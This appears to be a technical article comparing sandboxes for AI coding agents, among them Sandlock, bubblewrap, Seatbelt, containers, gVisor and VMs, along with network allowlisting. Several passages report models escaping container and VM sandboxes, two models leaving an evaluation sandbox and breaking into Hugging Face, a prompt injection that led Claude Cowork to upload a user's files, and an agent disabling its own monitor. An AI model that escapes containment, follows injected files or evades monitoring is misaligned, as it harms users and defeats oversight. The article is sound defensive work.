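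These problems long predate seccomp's referrals. According to Wang and Zheng, Tal Garfinkel's 2003 study of security tools that intercept system calls catalogued both argument races and indirect paths, where a program reaches a resource by a route the tool doesn't check. In 2007 Robert Watson demonstrated attacks on several such tools by changing a call's arguments after the tool had checked them.

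Linux has since added a large indirect path, io_uring, which lets a program put requests for file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each one. Seccomp filters can't inspect these requests. According to Tux Machines' *LWN on Rootkit, Cleanup on Aisle fsconfig(), Task-level io_uring Restrictions, and More* (2026), a program with access to io_uring can almost certainly get around its filter, so software that relies on seccomp turns io_uring off. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, was working on a way to restrict individual operations. Landlock's file rules still apply, because the kernel runs the same check however a request to open a file arrives.

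### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock combines Landlock, seccomp filters and a supervisor, and needs no administrator rights. Its main design rule is to make each decision as early as it can be made soundly. Landlock enforces rules that are known before the command starts, such as which directories the tests may write to, and the seccomp filters refuse dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the program does while running, such as those about connections to particular hosts, or about file writes when the user wants to review changes before keeping them.

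The harness can attach its own function to the supervisor to tighten the rules during a run. In Ana's case, the package installer needs the network, but the tests that follow may not need it. The function can wait for the test runner to start and then withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

To recognise the test runner, the function has to inspect the arguments of `execve`, the call that loads a new program. The supervisor can't make this call on the program's behalf, because `execve` replaces the program in the process that calls it. The call has to continue, and the kernel will read the arguments from memory again. To prevent them from being changed in between, Sandlock finds all the threads and processes that may share the caller's memory and stops them with `ptrace` until the call has completed. It also follows each new process from its creation, so that none can run before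 the supervisor has detected it.

Some systems forbid this use of `ptrace`. On those systems, Sandlock refuses the `execve` call, so a program may fail to start for a reason unrelated to what it was trying to do. If Sandlock allowed the call, the arguments might change after the check, and the harness could not detect that the check had become unreliable.

Frozen arguments are accurate, but they don't prove what a program does. Wang and Zheng treat them as a signal rather than a boundary, because an attacker can rename a program or write a new one that does the same thing. If the function doesn't recognise the test runner, the network stays available for longer than Ana intended. The Landlock rules still block access to her keys, because they don't depend on the function.

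Because of the same race, file paths never reach the function at all, and Landlock makes the decisions about them.

### Sandlock's tests

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock and did its only published evaluation, which they call preliminary. They first ran ten checks that the sandbox does what its rules specify, and all ten passed.

| Checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Read outside and inside the permitted directories | Refused, allowed |
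| Write outside and inside the permitted directories | Refused, allowed |
| Connect to a host off and on the allowlist | Refused, allowed |
| Read a private directory from a process without and with permission for it | Refused, allowed |
| Start more processes than a limit of 4 | Error |
| Use more memory than a limit of 64 MB | Process ended |

These tests cover ordinary operation well, but none of them involves a program that tries to get around the sandbox. In particular, none changes an argument while the supervisor is inspecting it, which is the attack that the freezing and copying are meant to prevent. A tool such as Chronos, which forces a change at the right moment, would test that better.

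Starting a trivial command in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, around 5 more than starting it directly. Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Over 500 commands, Sandlock would add about two and a half seconds, while starting a new Docker container for each would take more than two minutes.

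The researchers also measured Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients sending 100,000 requests.

| System | Writes per second | Reads per second | Slowest 1% of requests took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal (no sandbox) | 75,500 | 73,900 | 0.49 ms |
| Sandlock | 75,200 | 74,200 | 0.51 ms |
| Docker | About 76% of bare metal | About 76% of bare metal | Roughly three times as long |

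In the Redis test, the differences between Sandlock and bare metal are within the normal variation between runs. This is expected because Redis opens its files and connections early and then mostly reuses those descriptors, and because the test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces with very little involvement from the supervisor. Ana's test suite is a rather different load because it opens many files and starts many processes.

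Calls that go through the supervisor take longer. When two sandboxed programs exchanged small messages and the supervisor sent each one on their behalf, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Ten thousand short exchanges with a local test database would take about a third of a second longer. Starting processes is also slower when the harness inspects program arguments. Sandlock created about 1,900 processes per second from an already running program with inspection on, and about 30% more with it off.

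Python, Node.js, `make` and the test tool pytest all ran unmodified once the researchers gave them access to their temporary directories and `/dev/null`. The researchers have not yet tested a wider range of development tools.

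## How do process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines compare?

Landlock can't make an exception for a single file in a writable workspace, and it leaves calls such as `chmod` unrestricted. The best-known coding agents mostly use other mechanisms. Some of these give a command a different view of the same machine, and others give it a separate operating system. They differ mainly in how much of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) the agent's code can still reach.

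### Bubblewrap and private mounts

Bubblewrap is a Linux program that gives a command its own mount namespace, without needing administrator rights. A simplified call for Ana's tests might look like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / /
      --proc /proc --dev /dev
      --tmpfs /home/ana/private
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.claude/settings.json
                /home/ana/shop/.claude/settings.json
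      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net
      ./run-tests
```

Bubblewrap applies the mounts in order. It first makes the whole filesystem visible but read-only, then covers `private` with an empty temporary directory and makes the workspace writable. The last bind mount makes the settings file read-only again, an exception that Landlock rules couldn't make. The final options give the command its own process list and a network with no connection outside the sandbox.

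When the test script opens `/home/ana/private/keys.toml`, the kernel resolves the path as usual and finds an empty directory. Replacing `release` with a link to `private` leads to the same empty directory. But opening the hard link at `config/settings.toml` still reaches inode 5012, because the bind mount exposes every entry in the workspace.

A mount also needs an existing path to cover, so it can't by itself protect a settings file that doesn't exist yet. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now creates an empty read-only placeholder at such a path while a sandboxed command runs. If the session ends before it removes the placeholder, later sessions can't save settings there until the user deletes it.

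Bubblewrap needs a user namespace to create mounts without administrator rights, but user namespaces can also expose kernel code that an ordinary process never reaches. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict them by default. Anthropic's instructions add an exception for bubblewrap alone, whereas OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's version is safer for Ana because she needs user namespaces only for bubblewrap.

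### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

On a Mac, both companies use Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile, which is a list of rules about files, network connections and other operations. The macOS kernel checks the command and any processes it starts against these rules as they run.

On macOS, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs each command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox that enforces the profile, compares its rules with the path after symbolic links are resolved. Because `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, a rule for that directory has to name `/private/tmp` to take effect.

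A sandbox that checks each file access as it happens can protect files created after launch. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this for the company's sandbox runtime, which runs a whole program inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The runtime blocks writes to Git hooks because Git would later run them outside the sandbox. On macOS, this protection extends to repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it does not, because the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths only at launch. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

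Seatbelt causes its own compatibility problems. Some command-line programs written in Go can't verify encrypted connections under it. Claude Code's profile also blocks Apple Events, the messages that Mac programs use to control each other, because a command could use them to start applications outside the sandbox.

### Containers and gVisor

A container combines namespaces with an image, a packaged filesystem that has its own programs and libraries. The container software can also limit memory and processor time. Ana's home directory isn't in the image, so the tests can read her files only if she mounts them.

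Processes in a container still make system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, objects that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Ana also has to trust the software that sets the container up, such as runc. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in which runc leaked a descriptor for a host directory, which a crafted container could use to escape. The configuration matters just as much. For example, a container with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host.

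gVisor puts another layer between the program and the host's kernel. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, outside the real one. When the test runner calls `open`, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own code, which makes a limited set of requests to the host. A flaw in some rarely used Linux system call is then much harder to reach, because the test runner's call never arrives there directly.

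Reimplementing Linux, as gVisor does, has drawbacks. Wang and Zheng point to slower builds and to build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in gVisor, but may still face the restrictions that the host places on gVisor itself.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, on virtual hardware. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. An agent that takes over the guest kernel controls everything in the VM, but it still has to break through the hypervisor, a virtual device or some other channel to reach the host.

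These channels are hard to avoid. Ana wants the agent to edit her project, so the VM needs a shared folder or another way to copy files, and probably a virtual network card. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for cloud services, has few virtual devices. *Tracekit Box* runs each job in its own Firecracker VM.

| Approach | What restricts the command | What Ana has to trust | Start-up time | What the host can observe |
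|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Private mounts, process list and network | Host kernel, bubblewrap, the list of mounts | "Low-latency", according to Anthropic, which gives no number | Individual processes and their system calls |
| Seatbelt | Kernel checks against a profile | macOS kernel, the profile | The same description from Anthropic | Individual processes and their operations |
| Container | Namespaces, an image and resource limits | Host kernel, container software, its configuration | About 0.26 seconds for Docker, from Wang and Zheng | Individual processes and their system calls |
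| gVisor | A second kernel in an ordinary program | gVisor and the host calls it can make | "Container spin-up", according to Anthropic, which gives no number | gVisor's processes and requests |
| Virtual machine | A guest kernel on virtual hardware | Hypervisor, virtual devices, shared folders, parts of the host kernel | Low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, according to *Tracekit Box* | Mainly the hypervisor process |

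The Docker time follows from Wang and Zheng's comparison with Sandlock. The Firecracker range comes from earlier work that *Tracekit Box* cites. The two figures overlap and come from different machines, so they don't show whether Docker or Firecracker is faster. A desktop VM that boots a full system can take longer than Firecracker.

Much of this delay is avoidable. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites a study in which the kernel's isolation added very little to start-up time, and a system called Catalyzer that starts in under a millisecond by restoring a saved snapshot. A harness can also keep one container or VM running for the whole session, so Ana waits only once. But the agent's commands then share an environment, and a process left behind by one command can interfere with the next.

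### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic uses three of these approaches in different products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer, and the container's files last for one session. This limits the damage the code can do, but the agent can't work in the user's own directories.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and sandboxes commands with bubblewrap or Seatbelt. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, so they could read Ana's keys until she added a rule for `private`. Network access is blocked by default, and any connection the user allows must go through a proxy outside the sandbox.

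The network restriction limits the harm from such broad reading only while it holds. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. A command that has read Ana's keys can send them out if the network is open. If its file writes are unrestricted, it could also get around a network restriction by changing a program that later runs outside the sandbox with network access.

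The 84% drop in permission prompts comes from the same article. Anthropic measured it in its own internal use, and the figure counts interruptions, not harm prevented. The sandbox removes prompts only in the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically. Users can instead choose a mode that keeps the usual prompts, with the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that auto mode, which also reduces prompts, is Claude Code's default as of August 2026, so a developer who turns on the sandbox today may notice a smaller drop in prompts.

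Claude Cowork serves office workers, and Anthropic didn't want to ask them to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a VM with a Linux kernel, using Apple's virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The only parts of the host's disk in the VM are the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings. Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Users' credentials stay in the host's keychain.

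In the first version, the harness also ran inside the VM. No process outside the VM had the authority to run a command without the sandbox, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a careless click could cause a command to run unsandboxed. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the VM for reliability but kept code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still restricts the code the agent runs.

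Anthropic reports that the standard components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable, and that its own proxy failed. Its engineers had expected something similar, so they focused their review of claude.ai on the newer code around gVisor. This roughly fits Anderson's requirement. A few thousand lines of new code can be weaker than a large component that attackers have tested for years.

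### Codex on Linux, macOS and Windows

OpenAI's Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default. They can read most files and write to the workspace and temporary directories, but they can't use the network unless the user allows it. Inside the workspace, the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories are read-only because their contents can change how Git or Codex behaves later. The sandbox uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

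According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Windows has no direct equivalent, and its existing tools didn't suit a coding agent. AppContainer, the built-in application sandbox, requires a program to declare in advance what it needs, but Codex may start any compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable VM that would separate the agent from the user's files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.

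A third option was to mark the agent's processes as low-trust and the workspace as open to low-trust processes. This would have let every other low-trust process on the machine write to the workspace too.

OpenAI's engineers built their own sandbox around access control lists, which record who may use each file. They created an artificial identity, gave it permission to write to the workspace and attached it to the agent's commands through a write-restricted token. A token holds a process's identity and privileges. When a process has a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if the user has permission and at least one identity on the token's restricted list does too. The agent's commands therefore couldn't change an ordinary file in Ana's home directory, because Ana has permission to write to it but no identity on the list does.

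The first version had no comparable way to block the network. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and put fake versions of common connection programs ahead of the real ones. A program that opens its own connection, as many harmless ones do, bypasses both measures, so Wiesen calls this protection advisory.

Windows Firewall could enforce the rule, but it couldn't match the artificial identity. The current version therefore creates two extra local user accounts and adds a firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. Codex runs offline commands under that account. This makes installation more complicated, and it needs administrator approval once. The new accounts can't read Ana's home directory by default, so the installer grants them access to it. Her tools keep working, but the commands Codex runs can still read many of her private files.

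Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent reveal those secrets, unless the setup script saved a copy where the agent can read it.

### What runs outside the sandbox

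A product's "sandbox" setting may apply to only part of the product. For example, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start.

| What Claude Code runs | In the sandbox? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their children | Yes, if the user turns it on | Permission rules |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | No | Permission rules |
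| Built-in web tools | No | Permission rules |
| Hooks and local tool servers | No | They run with the user's full access |
| Commands the user has excluded, and approved retries | No | Permission rules or a prompt |

The arrangement in the second row made the `release/keys.toml` race possible. Anthropic also notes that blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from reading it.

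Another exception is that Claude may ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Depending on the mode, the user or an automated check decides, but if an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Ana can turn these retries off. She can also run all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or the sandbox runtime, which puts the file tools, hooks and tool servers behind the same boundary. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

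Ana therefore still has to trust the harness. According to Rashidi, researchers demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. The rules excluded attacks that only changed the model's output or relied on an unsafe mode, so the flaws were in the software around the model.

### When the sandbox cannot start

A missing package or an unsupported system can prevent a sandbox from starting. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code showed a warning and then ran commands without the sandbox. A newer version of the documentation keeps the default of running them unsandboxed. Claude Code's sandbox is also off until the user enables it, and it isn't available on native Windows.

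On 22 October, Anthropic (2026) narrowed Claude Code's fallback for commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox. If the sandbox is enabled but can't run, these commands now need approval before they write to directories on the sandbox's write list. The change doesn't make Claude Code stop when the sandbox is unavailable.

Ana has to set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` to make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. She also has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` to prevent commands that the sandbox has blocked from being retried outside it. Even with both settings, any command she has excluded from the sandbox still runs outside it.

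The default is convenient for users who want fewer prompts but poor for users who assume a boundary is in place. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime is stricter. It won't start if its settings file is invalid, and if the file is missing, it blocks network access and nearly all file writes.

Codex uses an installed copy of bubblewrap if it finds one, and otherwise a bundled helper, which still needs user namespaces. It warns at start-up if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create a namespace. Inside Docker, the host may block the features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox and relying on Docker for isolation. A malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, so OpenAI restricts this advice to trusted repositories.

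The first version of Claude Cowork ran its harness inside the VM and became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. The harness now runs outside the VM, so Claude can still answer the user and help diagnose the fault.

### Is a shared kernel the main danger?

People who recommend VMs argue that the Linux kernel, which all ordinary containers on a machine share, is too large to trust to contain a capable agent. Anthropic says a dedicated VM provides the strongest separation among its options. Docker promises "no path back to the host" from its agent sandboxes, which are small VMs with their own kernels.

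Two tests in 2026 partly supported this argument but also showed its limits. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested models on SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container scenarios. Leading models escaped through known misconfigurations but failed the hardest kernel-level scenarios and found no new flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. In August, Dinaburg reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber had escaped a general-purpose VM three times, even after he updated the VM's software.

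These results don't show that containers are safer than VMs, because the tests were run months apart on different models, and the second used a model that OpenAI offers for cybersecurity work. They suggest that many models can escape a badly configured container and that a second kernel isn't enough to contain the strongest ones, so Docker's promise is too absolute.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, takes the opposing view that escape gets too much attention. It discusses an incident in which two OpenAI models left an evaluation sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author blames poor construction, including an exit that depended on a single proxy and credentials that the models could steal and use. On this view, strong isolation achieves little if the sandbox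 holds secrets and has an open route to the internet.

In Claude Cowork, for example, a malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account. The VM worked as intended, but the upload went through an Anthropic address that the network rules permitted.

One side is concerned with whether code can cross the sandbox's boundary, and the other with what it can do without crossing. A VM that contained the employee's cloud credentials and allowed the upload wouldn't have changed the outcome of Anthropic's phishing exercise. But rules inside the sandbox also depend on the boundary holding. Removing Ana's keys from a container doesn't help if the agent takes over the host's kernel and reads them from her home directory.

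Which question matters more depends on what Ana runs. For everyday coding with a model that isn't trying to break out, a process sandbox without readable secrets or an open network is probably safer than a VM that has both. To test a model's hacking skills, she would want a separate machine with nothing valuable on it or near it on the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends using isolated machines, restricted networks and protected credentials together for agent-generated code.

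### Monitoring inside a virtual machine

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the processes on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When an agent runs in a process sandbox such as bubblewrap or Seatbelt, this software can observe the agent's test runner and package installer like any other programs. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork found that the software couldn't see inside its virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single hypervisor process.

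Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If Ana's employer relied on these logs, it might not learn until after the session ended that the agent had deleted a shared folder.

Running the monitor inside the VM would restore some of the detail. But an agent that gained administrator rights there might disable it, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamperproof. The host can still record traffic leaving the VM and changes to shared folders, because both pass through parts it controls.

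Easier auditing was also one reason Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the VM and onto the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, without the VM's isolation.

### A scale from 0 to 4

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is meant to make such differences comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. According to TechRadar, each layer is rated for strength from 0 to 4. The examples below apply this scale to mechanisms already described.

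| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A command that runs after the sandbox failed to start |
| 1 | The program can ignore the restriction | The network variables in the first Windows version of Codex |
| 2 | Software enforces it, and an operator can change it | A network proxy that the command can't avoid |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and the program can't undo it | Landlock, seccomp, namespaces |
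| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside | A VM without Ana's keys or a network card |

The scale distinguishes instructions that a program can ignore from rules that it can't. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so using a VM doesn't make up for exposed credentials.

The taxonomy is less good at showing how much of a product a score covers. Claude Code's file restrictions would earn a 3 for shell commands, but its hooks run with the user's full access. The taxonomy also advises combining products and taking the best score in each layer, which works only if every program passes through both products. If Ana's file tool runs outside the container, the container's score doesn't apply to that tool.

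A high score also doesn't measure resistance to attack. The project has scored 26 products, almost all from their documentation. It supplies a probe that users can run to check the claims.

### The missing comparison

Researchers haven't settled these questions with direct comparisons. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control, which gives an agent specific permissions for specific actions. No paper compared its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Each reported a success rate on its own set of attacks.

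A reader therefore can't tell whether a boundary such as IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party components, would stop more attacks than PORTICO, which withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends. It's also unclear how much protection each would add to the other. Rashidi considers SandboxEscapeBench one of the closest things to a common test, but found no paper that used it to compare the two kinds of system.

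*SideKernel* (2026) compared the usability of five small-VM sandboxes on macOS by testing them with 23 tasks that a coding agent might need to do. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12. The products have different purposes. Shuru, for instance, is meant to isolate individual tool runs for an agent on the host. The tests did not measure which attacks each sandbox would stop.

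## How can network access be limited to approved destinations?

Ana wants a rule such as "the tests may download libraries from `packages.example`". The rule names a website and an action, but when the package installer calls `connect`, the kernel receives only a numeric address and a port. A check at that point can identify a connection to port 443 at 203.0.113.20, but not which website the program is trying to reach there or whether it will download a library or upload Ana's keys.

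### One download in four steps

Suppose the installer needs version 2.1 of a library called `cart`.

1. The installer asks a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), for the address of `packages.example`. The question usually travels over UDP, a protocol that sends single packets without setting up a connection first. The answer is 203.0.113.20.
2. The installer calls `connect` with that address and port 443. This uses TCP, which sets up a lasting connection.
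3. The installer and the server agree on encryption through a protocol called TLS. The installer's first message normally contains the name `packages.example` in readable form, because one machine may host many websites and has to pick the right certificate, a signed document that proves which site it is.
4. The installer sends an HTTP request through the encrypted connection. The request contains a method (`GET`, which fetches something), the site's name again, a path such as `/cart/2.1`, and perhaps a password or key.

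| Step | Where a check can run | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The resolver | The name the program asked about | Where the program will connect |
| Connection | The kernel or a supervisor | The address and port | Which site at that address |
| Encryption | A proxy that reads the first message | The site name in that message | Whether the HTTP request names the same site |
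| HTTP request | A proxy that decrypts the traffic | The method, site, path and credentials | What the server does with the request |

Restricting domain name lookups is weak by itself, because a program that already has an IP address can skip the lookup. Only checking the decrypted request can reliably distinguish a download from an upload.

### Port rules, UDP and lookups

Landlock works at the second step and compares only port numbers. After declaring the network rights in its ruleset, Ana's harness could add these rules, in simplified form:

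```
add_rule(rules, port 443, CONNECT_TCP)
add_rule(rules, port 53,  CONNECT_TCP)
add_rule(rules, port 53,  CONNECT_SEND_UDP)
add_rule(rules, port 0,   BIND_UDP)
```

The first rule lets the installer reach web servers. The other three allow DNS lookups and follow an example by Salaün. DNS uses both TCP and UDP, and the rule on port 0 lets the kernel choose a local port for the UDP socket.

Port rules work well for a program that needs no network, or only a database on an unusual port. They work poorly for the web, where nearly every site uses port 443. The rules for port 53 also allow traffic to any server listening on that port, not just to Ana's resolver.

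Even a lookup through an approved resolver can carry data out. Resolvers pass queries about a domain to that domain's name servers, so whoever runs those servers can receive any text that a program puts in the name. A sandbox that must keep secrets from leaking therefore has to restrict lookups.

The UDP rules require Linux 7.2 or later. On an older kernel, a ruleset that forbids every TCP connection still leaves UDP open, which HTTP/3 uses. A harness on such a kernel needs a seccomp filter that blocks the creation of UDP sockets, or a sandbox with no network.

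### A private network with one exit

Bubblewrap can give a command its own network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. Claude Code then adds a single exit through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, UNIX sockets bridge the two sides. The installer's download now works like this:

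1. The installer connects to a local port inside the sandbox, where a small relay program is listening.
2. The relay passes the traffic to the proxy through a UNIX socket. This socket has a path in the filesystem, so the relay can reach it without a network.
3. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `packages.example` on port 443.
4. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the address, connects to it and passes data in both directions.

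The proxy looks up each domain name itself, and only after approving it, so the sandbox needs no access to DNS. This also stops programs from sending data out by looking up made-up domain names that contain it.

Programs usually get a proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Many programs read these variables, but nothing forces them to, which is why the network block in the first Windows version of Codex was only advisory. In a private network namespace, a program that ignores the variables has no route to the internet, so its connection fails.

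Programs that can't use a proxy stop working in this design. Docker's *Network policies* describes the same trade-off in the company's agent sandboxes, which send web traffic through a filtering proxy and block other TCP and UDP connections to external services. If Ana's tests connected directly to a remote database, they would fail in those sandboxes.

The open-source project agent-sandbox offers several levels of restriction, so a user can choose how much compatibility to give up.

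| Mode | What the command gets | What the sandbox restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The host's own network | Nothing |
| Filtered | A private network connected to the outside | Certain ports, such as those for sending email |
| Proxied | No network, only sockets that lead to a proxy | Names on a blocklist, and private addresses |
| Isolated | No network | All network traffic |

In both middle modes, the agent can reach any destination the user hasn't blocked, apart from the built-in exclusions. That may be enough to prevent some accidents, but an attacker can use a destination nobody thought to block. Claude Code instead uses an allowlist that starts empty, and it prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the automated check reviews them with the command.

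An empty allowlist should block all network access. Before version 0.0.16, Anthropic's sandbox runtime didn't properly enforce its network restrictions with an empty list, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, so a user who left the list empty to get the strictest setting could have ended up with an open network.

### What the proxy can reach

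The proxy can connect to places the sandbox can't, such as other services on Ana's laptop or her employer's internal network. This puts it in the same position as the file tool in the `release/keys.toml` race, where a privileged program used a name that somebody else could redirect. Anyone who controls the DNS records for `packages.example` can point the name at an internal address, and a proxy that checks only the name would then connect the installer to the service at that address. This attack is called DNS rebinding.

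Codex's proxy therefore makes a second check (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). After a name passes the allowlist, the proxy refuses the request if the address it resolves to is in a private range. The proxied mode of agent-sandbox has a similar check, which also covers the metadata service that many cloud providers offer at a fixed address. Programs on a rented machine can often get credentials from that service.

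The proxy also has to connect to the same address it checked. If it looks up the name again to connect, the answer may have changed since the check, which reintroduces the race condition.

Ana might turn off Codex's address check so that her tests can reach a database on her laptop. The setting applies to the whole network profile, so every other name on the allowlist could then lead to a private address too. Starting a test database inside the sandbox would be safer.

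### Sockets on the same machine

A network namespace doesn't isolate UNIX sockets that have a path, because programs reach them through the filesystem. The test script could therefore still use Ana's key agent or Docker's control socket from a sandbox with no internet connection.

On Linux, Claude Code can block UNIX sockets with an optional seccomp filter, which the user may have to install separately. Unlike Landlock's newer rules, the filter can't allow one UNIX socket and refuse another. The installer doesn't need to create UNIX sockets, because it reaches the relay over TCP.

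If the filter is missing on a Windows machine that runs Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment, a sandboxed command may be able to start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox. When a Linux command starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a UNIX socket. According to Anthropic, the sandbox can block this only if the user has installed the filter.

macOS has no network namespaces, so a sandboxed program shares the machine's loopback network, which connects programs on the same computer. Grida warns that in version 0.0.65 of Anthropic's runtime, the option that lets a Mac program accept local connections also lets it connect to other local services. If a program needs only one such connection, the harness can open it and pass on the connected socket. The program then gets that connection and no general access to the loopback network.

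### How Sandlock pins names

Sandlock limits destinations without a network namespace. Each rule specifies a protocol and a destination, such as TCP to `packages.example` on port 443. If there are no network rules, Landlock blocks every TCP connection and a seccomp filter blocks the creation of UDP sockets, according to Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*.

When the sandbox starts, Sandlock looks up each approved name once and writes the results into a substitute for `/etc/hosts`, a file that programs normally check before querying DNS. The installer then gets 203.0.113.20 for `packages.example` throughout the run, and the supervisor allows connections to that address. Later changes to the DNS record don't affect the sandbox. Fixing the addresses this way doesn't help if the record was already wrong at start-up.

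Fixed addresses can go out of date. Tensorlake, a company that sells sandboxes, says that content delivery networks, which serve websites from many machines, may change their addresses at any time. A site can then stop working even though its name is still on the approved list. This is unlikely to matter in a two-minute test run but could interrupt a session that lasts all day. Sandlock also can't accept a wildcard such as `*.packages.example`, because it needs each exact name to look up the addresses.

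When the installer calls `connect`, the supervisor checks its own copy of the destination and uses that copy to make the connection. It does the same when a program sends a UDP packet and specifies the address in the call. Landlock's newer UDP rules cover ports but not addresses, so this check is still needed.

Going through the supervisor raised the median round trip for small messages from 20 to 55 microseconds. The slowest 1% of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without a sandbox. Wang and Zheng measured a median of 19 microseconds in Docker, where the kernel handles established connections without a supervisor. If the policy contains only TCP port rules, Landlock enforces it and messages don't go through the supervisor.

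Pinning also can't separate websites that share an address. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a program allowed to connect to a legitimate service can sometimes reach an attacker's service at the same address. They solve this by also checking the HTTP request.

### Reading encrypted requests

To let the tests fetch libraries but not publish anything, the harness could start them with a rule about the request itself:

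```
sandlock run --http-allow "GET packages.example/*"
             --http-inject-ca /etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt
             -r /usr -r /lib -r /etc -w /home/ana/shop
             -- ./run-tests
```

Sandlock redirects the installer's web connection to a local proxy, which reads the method, site and path before forwarding the request. This works for plain HTTP without further setup. For an encrypted request, the proxy has to answer in place of `packages.example`, decrypt and check the request, and open its own encrypted connection to the real server.

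The installer would normally reject this because the proxy doesn't have the site's certificate. With the second option in the command, Sandlock creates a temporary certificate authority, which can sign a certificate for any site, and adds it to the list of authorities that the sandboxed programs trust. Some programs, including Node.js, have a built-in list and need an extra setting. Others accept only one particular certificate and won't work through the proxy.

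Without the certificate, Sandlock can check only the destination of encrypted traffic. According to Docs.rs, an HTTP rule for a site automatically allows connections to that site on ports 80 and 443. An encrypted upload to `packages.example` would therefore pass, even though Ana's rule mentions only `GET`.

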